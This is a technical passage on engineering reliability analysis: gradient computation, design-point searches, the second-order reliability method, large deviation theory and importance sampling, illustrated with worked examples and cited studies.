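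The adjoint method avoids the separate runs. Suppose the simulation finds a state y, such as the displacements of a structure, by solving equations R(y, u) = 0, and then computes G from y and u. Differentiating the equations gives

(∂R/∂y)(dy/du) = −∂R/∂u.

Solving this for dy/du would take one linear solve per input. But the gradient of G needs only the product of ∂G/∂y and dy/du, so one can solve a single linear system for a vector a instead:

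(∂R/∂y)ᵀ a = (∂G/∂y)ᵀ, and then dG/du = ∂G/∂u − aᵀ ∂R/∂u.

The number of inputs does not affect the number of linear solves. According to *MechFoundry* (2026), which describes an AI system that sets up and runs engineering analyses, the whole gradient takes one extra linear solve, while finite differences take one nonlinear solve per variable.

Automatic differentiation does something similar for computer code. A program is a long chain of elementary operations with known derivatives, which the software combines by the chain rule. Forward mode follows the effect of one input at a time, so it needs one pass per input, as *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026) explains. Reverse mode starts from the output, so one backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output, such as G, with respect to every input. It has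 to store a record of the forward calculation, and the memory this takes becomes a problem in long simulations.

The next table counts the cost of ten search steps, on the assumption that a reverse-mode gradient costs as much as four runs.

| Inputs | Finite differences (runs) | Reverse mode (equivalent runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 210 | 50 |
| 200 | 2,010 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,010 | 50 |

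Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, observe that such gradients are becoming more widely available. Physicists already use them in the same search, for what they call an instanton, the most likely route to a rare event. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018) finds instantons with adjoint gradients. Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, use automatic differentiation for very high-dimensional systems driven by random noise.

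Even a gradient that is quick to compute is no use to HLRF if it is zero, because the HLRF formula then divides by zero. All three HLRF variants failed this way on two of the 25 test problems of Santos and colleagues, both about water pressure in pipe networks, when the computed gradient became zero during the search.

### Searching on a surrogate model

If the simulation provides no gradient, the engineer can fit a surrogate, a fast model that imitates its output, and run the search on that. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (Robjanghvad and Youwai, 2026) does this for a soil slope three metres high. The soil's strength varies from place to place, and 200 standard normal variables describe the variation. A neural network trained to satisfy the equations of soil mechanics calculates the slope's factor of safety F, which is below 1 when the slope fails.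 The limit-state function is G = ln F.

They fitted three surrogates to 500 of these solutions and ran HLRF on each from the origin. Then they recalculated F at the three design points with the original solver and with Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program.

| Surrogate | Source of the gradient | β | Φ(−β) | F, original solver | F, Abaqus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Exact formula | 1.23 | 0.109 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
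| Gaussian process | Finite differences | 1.24 | 0.107 | 1.004 | 0.983 |
| Eight small neural networks | Automatic differentiation | 1.13 | 0.130 | 1.014 | 0.998 |

The three design points lie in almost the same direction, and F is within 2% of 1 at each. Plain Monte Carlo with the original solver gave 113 failures in 1,000 soils. The 95% interval for the failure probability, 0.095 to 0.134, contains all three estimates. HLRF with automatic differentiation, applied to a separate network that predicts the slope's whole response, gave β = 1.258, or a probability of 0.104. Evaluating a million random samples with that network also gave 0.104.

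This is good evidence that the approach works in 200 dimensions when the surface is nearly flat. ln F was so close to linear that the flexible surrogates were no more accurate than the linear one, which made the design point easy to find with HLRF. Failure was also not rare, with a probability of one in ten.

For a stronger soil, only one of 1,000 random samples failed. A linear surrogate fitted to those samples gave β = 2.96, or a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³. Adding 300 solutions from around the failure region moved β to 3.21 and the probability to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, closer to the reference estimate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴. The first surrogate had to extrapolate to reach the design point, which the search cannot detect. Recalculating F at the final point is a safeguard that takes little computation, but it confirms only that the point lies near the surface, and another failing point could still be closer to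 the origin.

### Why convergence proves so little

The same gap remains when the search uses the true G. Zhang and Der Kiureghian call their algorithm globally convergent, which in optimisation means that it converges from any starting point. It converges to a point that satisfies the optimality condition, but every local minimum and local maximum of the distance satisfies that condition.

One of the 25 test problems of Santos and colleagues shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Apart from a rotation of the axes, it is the running example with κ = −2:

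G(u) = 3 − u₁² − u₂.

All six algorithms in their comparison started at the origin and returned β = 3, which the paper counts as a success. But 1 + 3κ is −5, so (0, 3) is a local maximum of the distance from the origin along the surface. The true design points are (−1.58, 0.5) and (1.58, 0.5), at distance 1.66. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.049 at either of these points, compared with 0.00135 at (0, 3). Starting at (0.1, 0), plain HLRF moves away from (0, 3) and reaches (1.59, 0.48) in three steps. The origin is a common default start, for example in the R software that Moutoussamy and Walter document in *First-order reliability method*, so shifting the starting point by a small random amount is a sensible precaution.

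Checking the sign of 1 + βκ exposes a false minimum of this kind. No calculation at the point itself can reveal a second local minimum somewhere else. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, gives an example with two ways to fail. In rotated coordinates v and w, it is

G = min(0.6 + 0.05w² − 0.1v, 5 + v).

The first expression reaches zero at v = 6 and the second at v = −5, both with w = 0. At the origin the first is smaller, so the search follows its gradient and converges to v = 6. This gives β = 6 instead of 5, which makes the estimated failure probability about 290 times too small.

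### Restarts and spheres

The usual remedy is to repeat the search from random starting points and keep the closest result, but its success depends on where those points lie. In Breitung's example, the second expression is the smaller one at only about 4 in 100,000 points drawn from the standard normal distribution, so restarts drawn that way would almost never find the closer failure point. On a circle of radius 6, about 35% of starting points lead to it in one step. An engineer should therefore spread the restarts much more widely than the inputs vary, but no finite number of restarts can prove that the search hasn't missed a closer failure point.

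OpenTURNS's *Strong Maximum Test* describes a check to run after the search. It samples points on a sphere around the origin, with a radius slightly larger than β, and evaluates G at each. A strongly negative value away from the design point suggests that there is a failure point closer to the origin, and the engineer can restart the search from there. The check loses power quickly as inputs are added. If the missed surface is flat and also at distance β, and the sphere has a radius of 1.1β, the share of the sphere beyond the surface falls from 14% with two inputs to about one point in 19,000 with ten.

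Breitung proposes reversing the problem. Instead of minimising the distance on the surface G = 0, the search minimises G on a sphere of fixed radius γ:

minimise G(u) subject to ‖u‖ = γ.

It then increases γ until the minimum reaches zero. That radius is β, and the minimising point is u*. The minima for his example are as follows.

| Radius γ | Minimum of the first expression, at v = γ | Minimum of the second, at v = −γ | Minimum of G |
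|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a radius of about 4.9, the minimum of G on the sphere jumps from one side to the other. A method that only follows the previous minimum outwards misses this jump, so Breitung repeats the global search on every sphere. Restricting the search to a sphere also prevents it from diverging, and the minima at smaller radii show how G changes as the radius increases towards the failure region.

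Searching on spheres takes many more evaluations, as Breitung acknowledges. Each sphere can have several local minima, so the search on it again depends on multiple starts. Trần and Staat (2014), in their work on plates and shells, instead look for several design points one after another and combine the results.

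## What happens when the failure boundary is curved?

FORM gives the same result however sharply the surface bends at the design point, but the true probability changes. In the running example, the system fails at a given u₁ if u₂ is at least 3 + (κ/2)u₁². This has probability Φ(−3 − κu₁²/2), and averaging over u₁ gives the exact failure probability as a one-dimensional integral:

p = ∫ φ(u₁) Φ(−3 − κu₁²/2) du₁.

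The table compares this integral with FORM and with the best-known SORM formula, which Breitung published in 1984. For this example, Breitung's formula multiplies the FORM result by (1 + 3κ)^(−1/2).

| κ | FORM | Breitung's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.13 × 10⁻³ | 2.13 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
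| 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

FORM's estimate is 36% too low at a curvature of κ = −0.2, 29% too high at κ = 0.2 and about twice the true value at κ = 1. Choosing the wrong tail for a load has a much larger effect than errors of this size. But the errors multiply when the surface bends in several directions. With a curvature of 0.2 in each of ten directions, FORM's estimate is more than ten times the true value.

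### Deriving Breitung's formula

SORM replaces the limit-state surface by a parabolic one that has the same tangent plane and the same curvatures at the design point. To describe it, rotate the axes so that s measures distance along α, the direction of the design point, and the other coordinates v₁, v₂, …, vₙ₋₁ lie along the principal directions of the surface. The parabolic surface is then

s = β + U, with U = ½ Σ κⱼvⱼ².

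For given values of the vⱼ, the system fails with probability Φ(−β − U). Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, accordingly writes the failure probability as an average over the vⱼ:

p ≈ E[Φ(−β − U)].

Breitung's formula is a Laplace approximation of this average. Laplace's method approximates the integral of a sharply peaked function by replacing the logarithm of the function with a quadratic around the peak, which leaves a Gaussian integral with a known value.

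Start with the tail of the normal distribution. At a small extra distance w beyond β, the density is

φ(β + w) = φ(β) exp(−βw) exp(−w²/2).

When β is large, the density falls by a factor of e over a distance of only about 1/β. Only very small values of w matter, and for these the last factor is close to 1. The tail probability therefore falls at nearly the same rate:

Φ(−β − w) ≈ Φ(−β) exp(−βw).

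Now set w = U. The exponent is quadratic in each vⱼ, so it combines with the normal density of vⱼ:

exp(−vⱼ²/2) exp(−βκⱼvⱼ²/2) = exp(−(1 + βκⱼ)vⱼ²/2).

Integrating over vⱼ and dividing by √(2π) gives (1 + βκⱼ)^(−1/2), provided that 1 + βκⱼ is positive. Multiplying the results for all n − 1 directions gives Breitung's formula:

p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκⱼ)^(−1/2).

The quantity 1 + βκ, which also appeared in the search for the design point, measures how fast the squared distance from the origin grows along the surface. If that distance grows quickly, the probability density falls off quickly on either side of the design point, and less of the surface contributes to p.

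Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, state that Breitung's formula becomes exact as β goes to infinity while every βκⱼ stays fixed. Geometrically, this limit enlarges the whole failure region about the origin without changing its shape. Doubling every length doubles β and halves each curvature. For example, going from β = 3 and κ = 0.2 to β = 6 and κ = 0.1 reduces the formula's error from 2.3% to 0.6%.

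Some problems follow this limit naturally. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives an example with two standard normal inputs, in which failure occurs when their product exceeds β²/2. The failure region has two identical branches on opposite sides of the origin, each with its own design point, and βκ is 1 for every β. Breitung's formula gives Φ(−β)/√2 for each branch, and their sum agrees with the exact probability as β grows.

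In this limit, the ratio of the FORM estimate to the true probability tends to ∏ (1 + βκⱼ)^(1/2), so the relative error remains however rare the failure is. Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020) therefore conclude in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* that FORM is not asymptotically exact in general.

### Corrections for moderate β

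At β = 3, the tail falls somewhat faster than exp(−βw). Its actual rate of decline at w = 0 is φ(β)/Φ(−β), which is 3.28 instead of 3. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz used this rate in a formula they published in 1988:

p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + κⱼφ(β)/Φ(−β))^(−1/2).

Adhikari shows that φ(β)/Φ(−β) expands as β + 1/β − 2/β³ + …, so Breitung's formula keeps only the first term of this expansion. In 2004 he judged that the Hohenbichler-Rackwitz formula was possibly the best simple formula available.

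Tvedt's formula, from 1983, instead adds two terms to Breitung's. With the abbreviation B(t) = ∏ (1 + tκⱼ)^(−1/2), it is

p ≈ Φ(−β)B(β) + [βΦ(−β) − φ(β)] {B(β) − B(β + 1)} + (β + 1) [βΦ(−β) − φ(β)] {B(β) − Re B(β + i)},

where i is the imaginary unit and Re takes the real part. The errors of the three formulas in the running example, relative to the exact integral, are as follows.

| κ | Breitung | Hohenbichler-Rackwitz | Tvedt |
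|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.3% | +1.8% | −0.5% |
| 0.2 | +2.3% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| −0.2 | +0.4% | +8.4% | +3.1% |
| −0.3 | +42% | +267% | no real value |

The Hohenbichler-Rackwitz and Tvedt corrections both improve the estimate when the surface bends away from the origin, and Tvedt's improves it more. When the surface bends towards the origin, both make the estimate worse, because they bring the formula closer to a division by zero. Breitung's formula divides by zero at κ = −0.333, the Hohenbichler-Rackwitz formula at κ = −0.305 and Tvedt's at κ = −0.25.

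Zhao and Ono found a similar pattern in larger tests. With eight variables and β = 2, Tvedt's formula was accurate for positive curvatures but had large errors for strongly negative ones. It also became less reliable as variables were added. With a curvature of 0.1 in every direction, it no longer gave a valid probability when there were more than 30 variables. When some curvatures were positive and others negative, every formula they compared had significant errors, including a new one that they had fitted to many computed cases.

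An engineer who has the curvatures can avoid these errors by evaluating the average E[Φ(−β − U)] numerically, which requires no further runs of the simulation. Adhikari notes that numerical methods can do this exactly and quite efficiently. He still sees a use for simple formulas in understanding numerical results and in early design, when engineers want to see how the failure probability depends on each parameter.

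### What the curvatures cost

Curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of G. Only bending along the surface matters, so the engineer removes the direction α with the projection P = I − ααᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and divides by the length of the gradient:

A = P ∇²G(u*) P / ‖∇G(u*)‖.

The eigenvalues of A are the principal curvatures, plus one zero for the direction α. In the running example, the gradient at (0, 3) has length 1, and the only nonzero entry of A is κ.

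Computing the full Hessian from values of G alone takes about n²/2 extra runs for n inputs, or some 20,000 runs for 200 inputs. If the simulation supplies gradients, finite differences between them need only n extra gradients. If each gradient takes as much computation as four runs, 200 inputs need the equivalent of 800 runs.

Often only a few curvatures matter, because a direction with κⱼ close to zero contributes a factor close to 1. Tong and colleagues therefore calculate only the largest eigenvalues, using algorithms that need the matrix's products with chosen vectors but not the matrix itself. These algorithms usually need only slightly more products than there are eigenvalues that matter. In their model of tsunamis caused by 20 random slips along an undersea fault, few eigenvalues mattered, and the number did not grow as the event became rarer. Schorlepp and Grafke obtain the products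 by automatic differentiation.

Zhao and Ono reduce the work by calculating only the sum of the curvatures, which requires second derivatives along the n axes and along α, or about 2n extra runs. They then treat the surface as if it bent equally in all directions. This fails when curvatures of opposite sign cancel. For example, curvatures of 0.2 and −0.2 sum to zero, so the method makes no correction to FORM, whereas Breitung's formula raises the probability by 25% at β = 3.

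Another approach, point fitting, fits the parabola to points on the surface. From the design point, the engineer moves a set distance sideways in each direction, searches for a point where G is zero, and fits a parabola through these points. Chiron (2023), in *Estimation de probabilité de défaillance et de sa sensibilité locale*, recommends point fitting when an accurate Hessian is unavailable. It takes at least 2(n − 1) searches, each with several runs, but it measures the surface over the distance that matters for the probability.

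### Where SORM breaks down

Adhikari distinguishes three sources of error in SORM: replacing the failure surface with a quadratic one, replacing the input density with a normal one, and evaluating the resulting probability inexactly. Working in standard normal space avoids the second. The Hohenbichler-Rackwitz and Tvedt formulas reduce only the third, so they don't help if the quadratic surface fits the real one poorly.

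As a curvature approaches −1/β, the formula's estimate grows without bound, which gives some warning that it is unreliable. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) reports that SORM expressions can contain singularities. In the running example, Breitung's formula goes to infinity at κ = −1/3, although the true probability there is 3.4 × 10⁻³. The surface then has the same curvature as the circle of radius 3, so the Gaussian in Laplace's method becomes flat and its integral infinite. The fourth-order term κ²u₁⁴/4 in the squared distance keeps the true probability finite, but a second-order method omits it.

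Other failures give no warning. Suppose the surface is almost flat but has a small ripple:

u₂ = 3 + 0.01(1 − cos 10u₁).

The ripple is never higher than 0.02, and the true failure probability is 1.31 × 10⁻³, close to the FORM value. But the curvature at (0, 3) is 0.01 × 10² = 1, so SORM with Breitung's formula gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, about half the true value and much less accurate than FORM. Fitting points three units to either side would give a curvature of about 0.002 and almost the right probability.

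Curvature is undefined at a kink in the failure surface, but a program may still calculate a value if the design point is there. For the surface u₂ = 3 + |u₁|, a second difference with a step of 0.001 gives κ = 2,000. Breitung's formula then gives a failure probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Halving the step would double the calculated curvature, so repeating the calculation with a different step is an easy way to detect this problem.

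The failure region may also end a short way beyond the design point. A machine that resonates only in a narrow band of speeds might fail when u₂ is between 3 and 3.1 and be safe again above 3.1. The surface at u₂ = 3 is flat, so FORM and SORM both give 1.35 × 10⁻³. The true probability is Φ(−3) − Φ(−3.1) = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right.

### Surfaces from real structural models

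Barbato, Gu and Conte, in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, examined how far limit-state surfaces depart from their approximations. They compared FORM and SORM with simulation on a formula with three inputs and on a finite-element model of a two-storey reinforced concrete frame. The frame has 14 random inputs and fails when its roof moves sideways by more than 14.4 centimetres.

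| Problem | β | Largest βκ | FORM | Breitung | Hohenbichler-Rackwitz | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input formula | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.129 |
| Concrete frame | 2.05 | −0.05 | 0.0203 | 0.0209 | 0.0211 | 0.0221 |

In the first problem, SORM removes most of the error, even though β is far too small for an argument that assumes large β to apply. The failure boundary for the concrete frame is nearly flat, and FORM is only 8% too low. SORM corrects less than half of that shortfall. The remaining error is more than twice the simulation's standard error, so it probably reflects features of the boundary that the curvatures at the design point do not capture. Still, the simulation took about 2,000 times as much computation as SORM.

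The failure boundary in their third problem is much more strongly curved. The problem models a steel frame as a single mass on a spring that yields, under five seconds of random ground shaking described by 500 normal variables. For failure at the end of the five seconds, β is 3.41 and the three largest values of βκ are 18.0, 3.9 and 1.1. Breitung's formula would divide the FORM probability by about 15. Barbato and colleagues used FORM to estimate how often the roof displacement crosses its limit, but their estimate was far from the simulated rate. They attribute most of the error to the curvature of the surfaces.

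Nearly all the bending was in three of the 500 dimensions, so an engineer can check the approximation directly. Barbato and colleagues trace the real surface in planes that each contain α and one of the most curved directions. This took 58 runs for one plane of the concrete frame and 285 for three planes of the steel frame. Such a trace would reveal the ripple, and the kink if the plane crosses it. Finding a surface that turns back would require continuing the trace well beyond the design point, which may be impossible. In the concrete frame, the finite-element program failed to converge over much of the failure region, so G had no value there until the analysts repeated those runs with smaller load steps.

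Like FORM, SORM provides no error estimate, which Chiron considers the major weakness of both methods. Schorlepp and Grafke defend SORM for very large problems, but when the failure region is complicated, they advise using it as a first step rather than as a replacement for sampling.

### The same formula from large deviation theory

Mathematicians reached the same approximation through large deviation theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. Its central object is the rate function I, which measures how unlikely each outcome is. The theory looks for the failing outcome with the smallest I, and its basic result is

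ln p ≈ −I at that outcome,

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as failure becomes rarer.

For standard normal inputs, I(u) = ½‖u‖². The outcome with the smallest I is then the design point, where I = β²/2. As a probability, exp(−β²/2) is far too large, so a sharper version multiplies it by a prefactor. Tong and colleagues derive it by Laplace's method from the curvatures at the design point:

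p ≈ (φ(β)/β) ∏ (1 + βκⱼ)^(−1/2).

This is Breitung's formula with φ(β)/β in place of Φ(−β). The two agree as β goes to infinity, but at β = 3, φ(β)/β is 9% larger than Φ(−β), so Breitung's version is preferable in practice. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a study of power grids, likewise identifies its first-order and second-order large-deviation formulas with FORM and SORM when the inputs are Gaussian.

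The routes separate when inputs are not normal. Engineers transform the inputs and minimise ‖u‖, whereas large deviation theory can stay in the original units, with the rate function

I(x) = max over η of [η·x − ln E exp(η·X)].

In one example, a system carries an exponentially distributed load X₁ with mean 1 and an independent standard normal load X₂, and it fails when X₁ + X₂ reaches 8. The rate function is x₁ − 1 − ln x₁ + x₂²/2, and its minimum on the failure region is 4.54, at (7.14, 0.86). The FORM design point is nearby, at (7.08, 0.92) in the original units, with β = 3.27. But the large-deviation estimate of the failure probability is exp(−4.54) = 0.0106, while the FORM estimate is Φ(−3.27) = 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, close to the true value of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. The large-deviation estimate needs a prefactor to be as accurate as FORM, and Tong and colleagues note that such formulas must be derived separately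 for each type of distribution.

This route does not work for a lognormal load, because the average of exp(ηX) is infinite for every positive η. The rate function is therefore zero for all loads above the mean, and minimising it gives no information about how the system fails. The transformation to standard normal space still works for such a load.

Gaussian mixtures, weighted combinations of normal distributions, suit the large-deviation approach better. *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (Tong, Subramanyam and Rao, 2020) minimises the rate function of the whole mixture and derives first-order and second-order estimates from the derivatives at the minimiser. The study of power grids also uses a mixture and adds up the contributions of its normal components.

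Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory*, apply the theory to the output of a structural model instead of its inputs. They estimate the average of exp(tG) from random samples and use the result to guide the design of beams. Their sign convention is the opposite one, so large values of G mean failure. This method avoids approximating the surface locally. But for rare failures t is large, and the few most extreme samples dominate the average, so the method has the same problem as plain Monte Carlo. Maghazeh and colleagues correct the failure probability every few iterations with a separate sampling method.

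## How does importance sampling at the design point work?

Importance sampling also starts from the design point, but uses it only to choose where to sample. It then runs the real simulation at each sample to check whether it fails, so unlike FORM and SORM, it does not approximate the limit-state surface.

1. Find the design point u*, as for FORM.
2. Draw N points from a normal density centred at u*, with variance 1 in every direction.
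3. Run the simulation at each point.
4. Score each failing point by its importance weight and each safe point by zero. The average score is the estimate of p.

The proposal density is the true density moved from the origin to u*, so q(u) = φ(u − u*), and the weight has a simple form:

φ(u)/q(u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2 + ‖u − u*‖²/2) = exp(−u*·u + β²/2).

In the running example, u* is (0, 3) and the weight is exp(4.5 − 3u₂). Here are four possible draws and their outcomes for two curvatures.

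| Draw (u₁, u₂) | Weight | κ = 1 | κ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3.4) | 0.0033 | Fails | Fails |
| (−0.3, 4.1) | 0.0004 | Fails | Fails |
| (1.2, 3.4) | 0.0033 | Safe | Fails |
| (1.5, 2.8) | 0.0202 | Safe | Fails |

FORM treats every point with u₂ ≥ 3 as a failure, so it would count the first three draws and omit the fourth. With κ = 1, the third draw is safe, so it scores zero, which lowers the estimate. With κ = −0.2, the fourth draw fails, which raises the estimate. Over many draws, these corrections remove the error that FORM and SORM make by approximating the shape of the failure boundary.

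The scatter of the scores also gives a standard error, which neither FORM nor SORM provides. The method still assumes that most of the failure probability lies near u*. If much of it lies far from u*, the sample may contain no points from that region, and the standard error will not reflect the omission.

### Counting runs for a flat surface

The number of runs depends on the second moment of a score, which is the average of its square. Let M be the second moment divided by p². An error of δ then requires

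N = (M − 1)/δ².

For plain Monte Carlo, M is 1/p, which gives the formula used earlier. For importance sampling, the second moment is

∫ (φ/q)² q du = ∫ (φ/q) φ du, taken over the failure region.

On a flat surface only the distance s along the direction of the design point matters. The system fails when s ≥ β, and the weight is exp(−βs + β²/2). Completing the square gives exp(−βs) φ(s) = exp(β²/2) φ(s + β), so the second moment is

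∫ exp(−βs + β²/2) φ(s) ds, from β to infinity, = e^(β²) Φ(−2β).

Dividing by p² = Φ(−β)² gives M.

| β | M | Importance sampling, runs for 5% error | Plain Monte Carlo, runs for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.34 | 940 | 17,200 |
| 3 | 4.39 | 1,350 | 296,000 |
| 4 | 5.51 | 1,800 | 12.6 million |
| 5 | 6.68 | 2,270 | 1.4 billion |

From β = 3 to β = 5 the failure probability falls by a factor of about 4,700, while the number of runs does not even double. For large β, the approximation Φ(−x) ≈ φ(x)/x turns M into

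M ≈ √(π/2) β ≈ 1.25β,

so the cost grows only in proportion to β. *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis* (2015) works through the case β = 2 with a single input and finds that the shift reduces the relative error by a factor of more than 4. The first row of the table gives 4.3, the square root of the ratio between the two run counts.

### Curved surfaces

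For the running example, the second moment is e⁹ times the average of Φ(−6 − κu₁²/2) over u₁. Evaluating that average numerically gives the following run counts.

| κ | FORM | Exact p | Share of draws that fail | Importance sampling, runs for 5% error | Plain Monte Carlo, runs for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 35% | 2,490 | 624,000 |
| 0 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 50% | 1,350 | 296,000 |
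| −0.2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.13 × 10⁻³ | 54% | 4,030 | 188,000 |

A thousand runs are enough to show FORM's error in both curved cases. With κ = 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the FORM value is about 14 standard errors above the true probability. With κ = −0.2, the standard error is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the FORM value is 3.6 standard errors too low.

The case κ = −0.2 needs the most runs, although its failures are the most common. On a flat surface with β = 3, no failing point has a weight above exp(−4.5) = 0.011. When the surface bends towards the origin, points far to the side fail at smaller u₂, where weights are much larger. For example, the point (4, 1.4) lies on the surface and has a weight of 1.35. About half of the second moment comes from draws with u₁ beyond ±3, which make up 0.3% of the sample, or about three in a thousand runs. If a sample happens to contain none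 of these draws, both the estimate and its standard error are too low.

*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that exclude this behaviour. The second moment equals e^(β²) times the probability that a normal variable centred at −u* lands in the failure region. So u* must be the failing point closest to −u* as well as to the origin. Near the design point this requires 1 + 2βκ > 0 for every principal curvature, whereas SORM requires only 1 + βκ > 0. At β = 3 the limit is κ = −0.167, so κ = −0.2 violates the condition. In that case, the failing points (±3.16, 2) are 5.92 from −u* = (0, −3), while the design point is 6 away.

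At β = 3 the violation does little harm. But if failure becomes rarer while βκ stays at −0.6, M grows roughly like exp(β²/18) instead of in proportion to β. This exponential is 1.6 at β = 3, 4 at β = 5 and about 260 at β = 10.

### Where the method came from

Shinozuka (1983), in *Basic Analysis of Structural Safety*, recommended Monte Carlo techniques as a practical alternative to other methods of calculating failure probabilities. He also suggested replacing the usual design point with the point of maximum likelihood. Melchers wrote a research report on efficient sampling in 1984. Harbitz (1986), in *An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation*, proposed leaving out the region known to be safe from the reliability index. Schuëller and Stix (1987), in *A critical appraisal of methods to determine failure probabilities*, reviewed the existing methods.

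The method is now in commercial software, including an Ansys engineering package whose version *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)* attributes to Bourgund and Bucher (1986). That version samples in the original units, moving the mean to the design point while keeping each input's distribution type, variance and correlations. According to the documentation, the method can overcome FORM's linearisation error if the search finds the right design point, which requires a smooth limit-state function and a unique design point.

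Hohenbichler and Rackwitz kept the SORM estimate and used importance sampling only to measure its remaining error, which gave them a correction factor. With enough samples, the corrected estimate can reach any accuracy the engineer wants.

### Sampling only outside the β-sphere

Since no failure lies closer to the origin than β, an analyst can sample from the true density restricted to the outside of the sphere of that radius, the β-sphere, and multiply the fraction of failures by the probability of landing outside:

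p = P(‖u‖ > β) × P(G ≤ 0, given ‖u‖ > β).

One can draw such a point by choosing a random direction and then a distance from the part of the distance distribution above β. With two inputs, the distance is √(β² − 2 ln U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1.

For a flat surface at β = 3 with two inputs, 12% of the points outside the sphere fail. Reaching an error of 5% then takes about 2,900 runs, compared with 296,000 for plain Monte Carlo. With ten inputs, the sphere excludes less than half of the density, and the number rises to 157,000. The sphere by itself is therefore useful only when there are few inputs.

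Sampling outside the sphere of radius β has the advantage of using only the distance β and not the direction of u*, so the samples cover every side of the origin. Vořechovský adds an outer sphere, beyond which the remaining probability is negligible, and samples in the ring between the two. The method requires the correct β. In Breitung's example, where the search gives β = 6 instead of 5, sampling outside a sphere of radius 6 would omit about 99% of the failure probability.

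The β-sphere also saves simulation runs when the draws come from the design-point proposal. At β = 3 with two inputs, 43% of the draws centred at u* land inside the sphere. The analyst can score these zero without running the simulation, so the 1,350 draws for a flat surface take about 770 runs.

### Fewer wasted draws

Even on a flat surface, the design-point proposal wastes many draws. Half of them land in the safe region, and many of the others land too deep in the failure region. At β = 3, 32% of the failing draws land more than one unit beyond the surface, where only 2.3% of the failure probability lies. The draws spread about one unit to either side of the surface, while most of the failure probability lies within about 1/β of it. Li and colleagues attribute the growth of M to this mismatch.

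A better proposal matches the decay of the true density beyond the surface, which is roughly exponential with rate β. The sampler draws t from that exponential distribution, places the sample at distance β + t along the normal, and keeps the original distribution in the other directions. On a flat surface the weight is then (φ(β)/β) exp(−t²/2), which varies little. At β = 3, ten draws are enough for an error of 5%.

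On a curved surface the exponential has to start from the surface, whose exact position is unknown. Li and colleagues start it from the SORM parabola instead and narrow or widen the sideways spread to match the curvatures. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) independently arrived at essentially the same proposal in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*. Because the true surface can dip below the parabola, a proposal that covered only the points above it would miss some failures and give a biased estimate. Both groups therefore send a share of the draws below the parabola. If half the draws go there and the parabola is exact, that half is wasted, which raises the number of draws needed for a 5% error to about 400, however rare the failure. Wang and colleagues also prove an error bound for finite samples, which holds if no draw lands too far from the design point. This condition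 is very likely to be met when failure is rare.

Li and colleagues' second remedy is similar to the correction factor of Hohenbichler and Rackwitz. They keep the ordinary design-point proposal and score every draw twice, once with the true surface and once with the SORM parabola. The exact average of the parabola scores is known, so the analyst can measure the error in their sample average and use it to correct the main estimate. With this technique, called a control variate, the sampling errors cancel except where the two surfaces differ.

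Their first test has two coupled equations driven by random noise, which amounts to 4,000 normal inputs. As they reduced the noise, the probability of the event fell from 0.19 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The relative error grew with the ordinary design-point proposal but shrank with the exponential proposal.

All these improvements need the curvatures at the design point. Cross-entropy methods instead adjust the proposal over several rounds of sampling to fit the failures found so far. *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes these methods as a popular recent approach and notes that some start from design points.

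### Line sampling

An analyst can also avoid sampling along the normal altogether. Line sampling draws a random point v in the plane through the origin perpendicular to α, the direction of the design point. It then follows the line through v parallel to α until it meets the limit-state surface at some distance c(v). The coordinate along the line is a standard normal variable, independent of v, so the probability of failure on that line is Φ(−c(v)). Averaging over the lines gives

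p = E[Φ(−c(v))].

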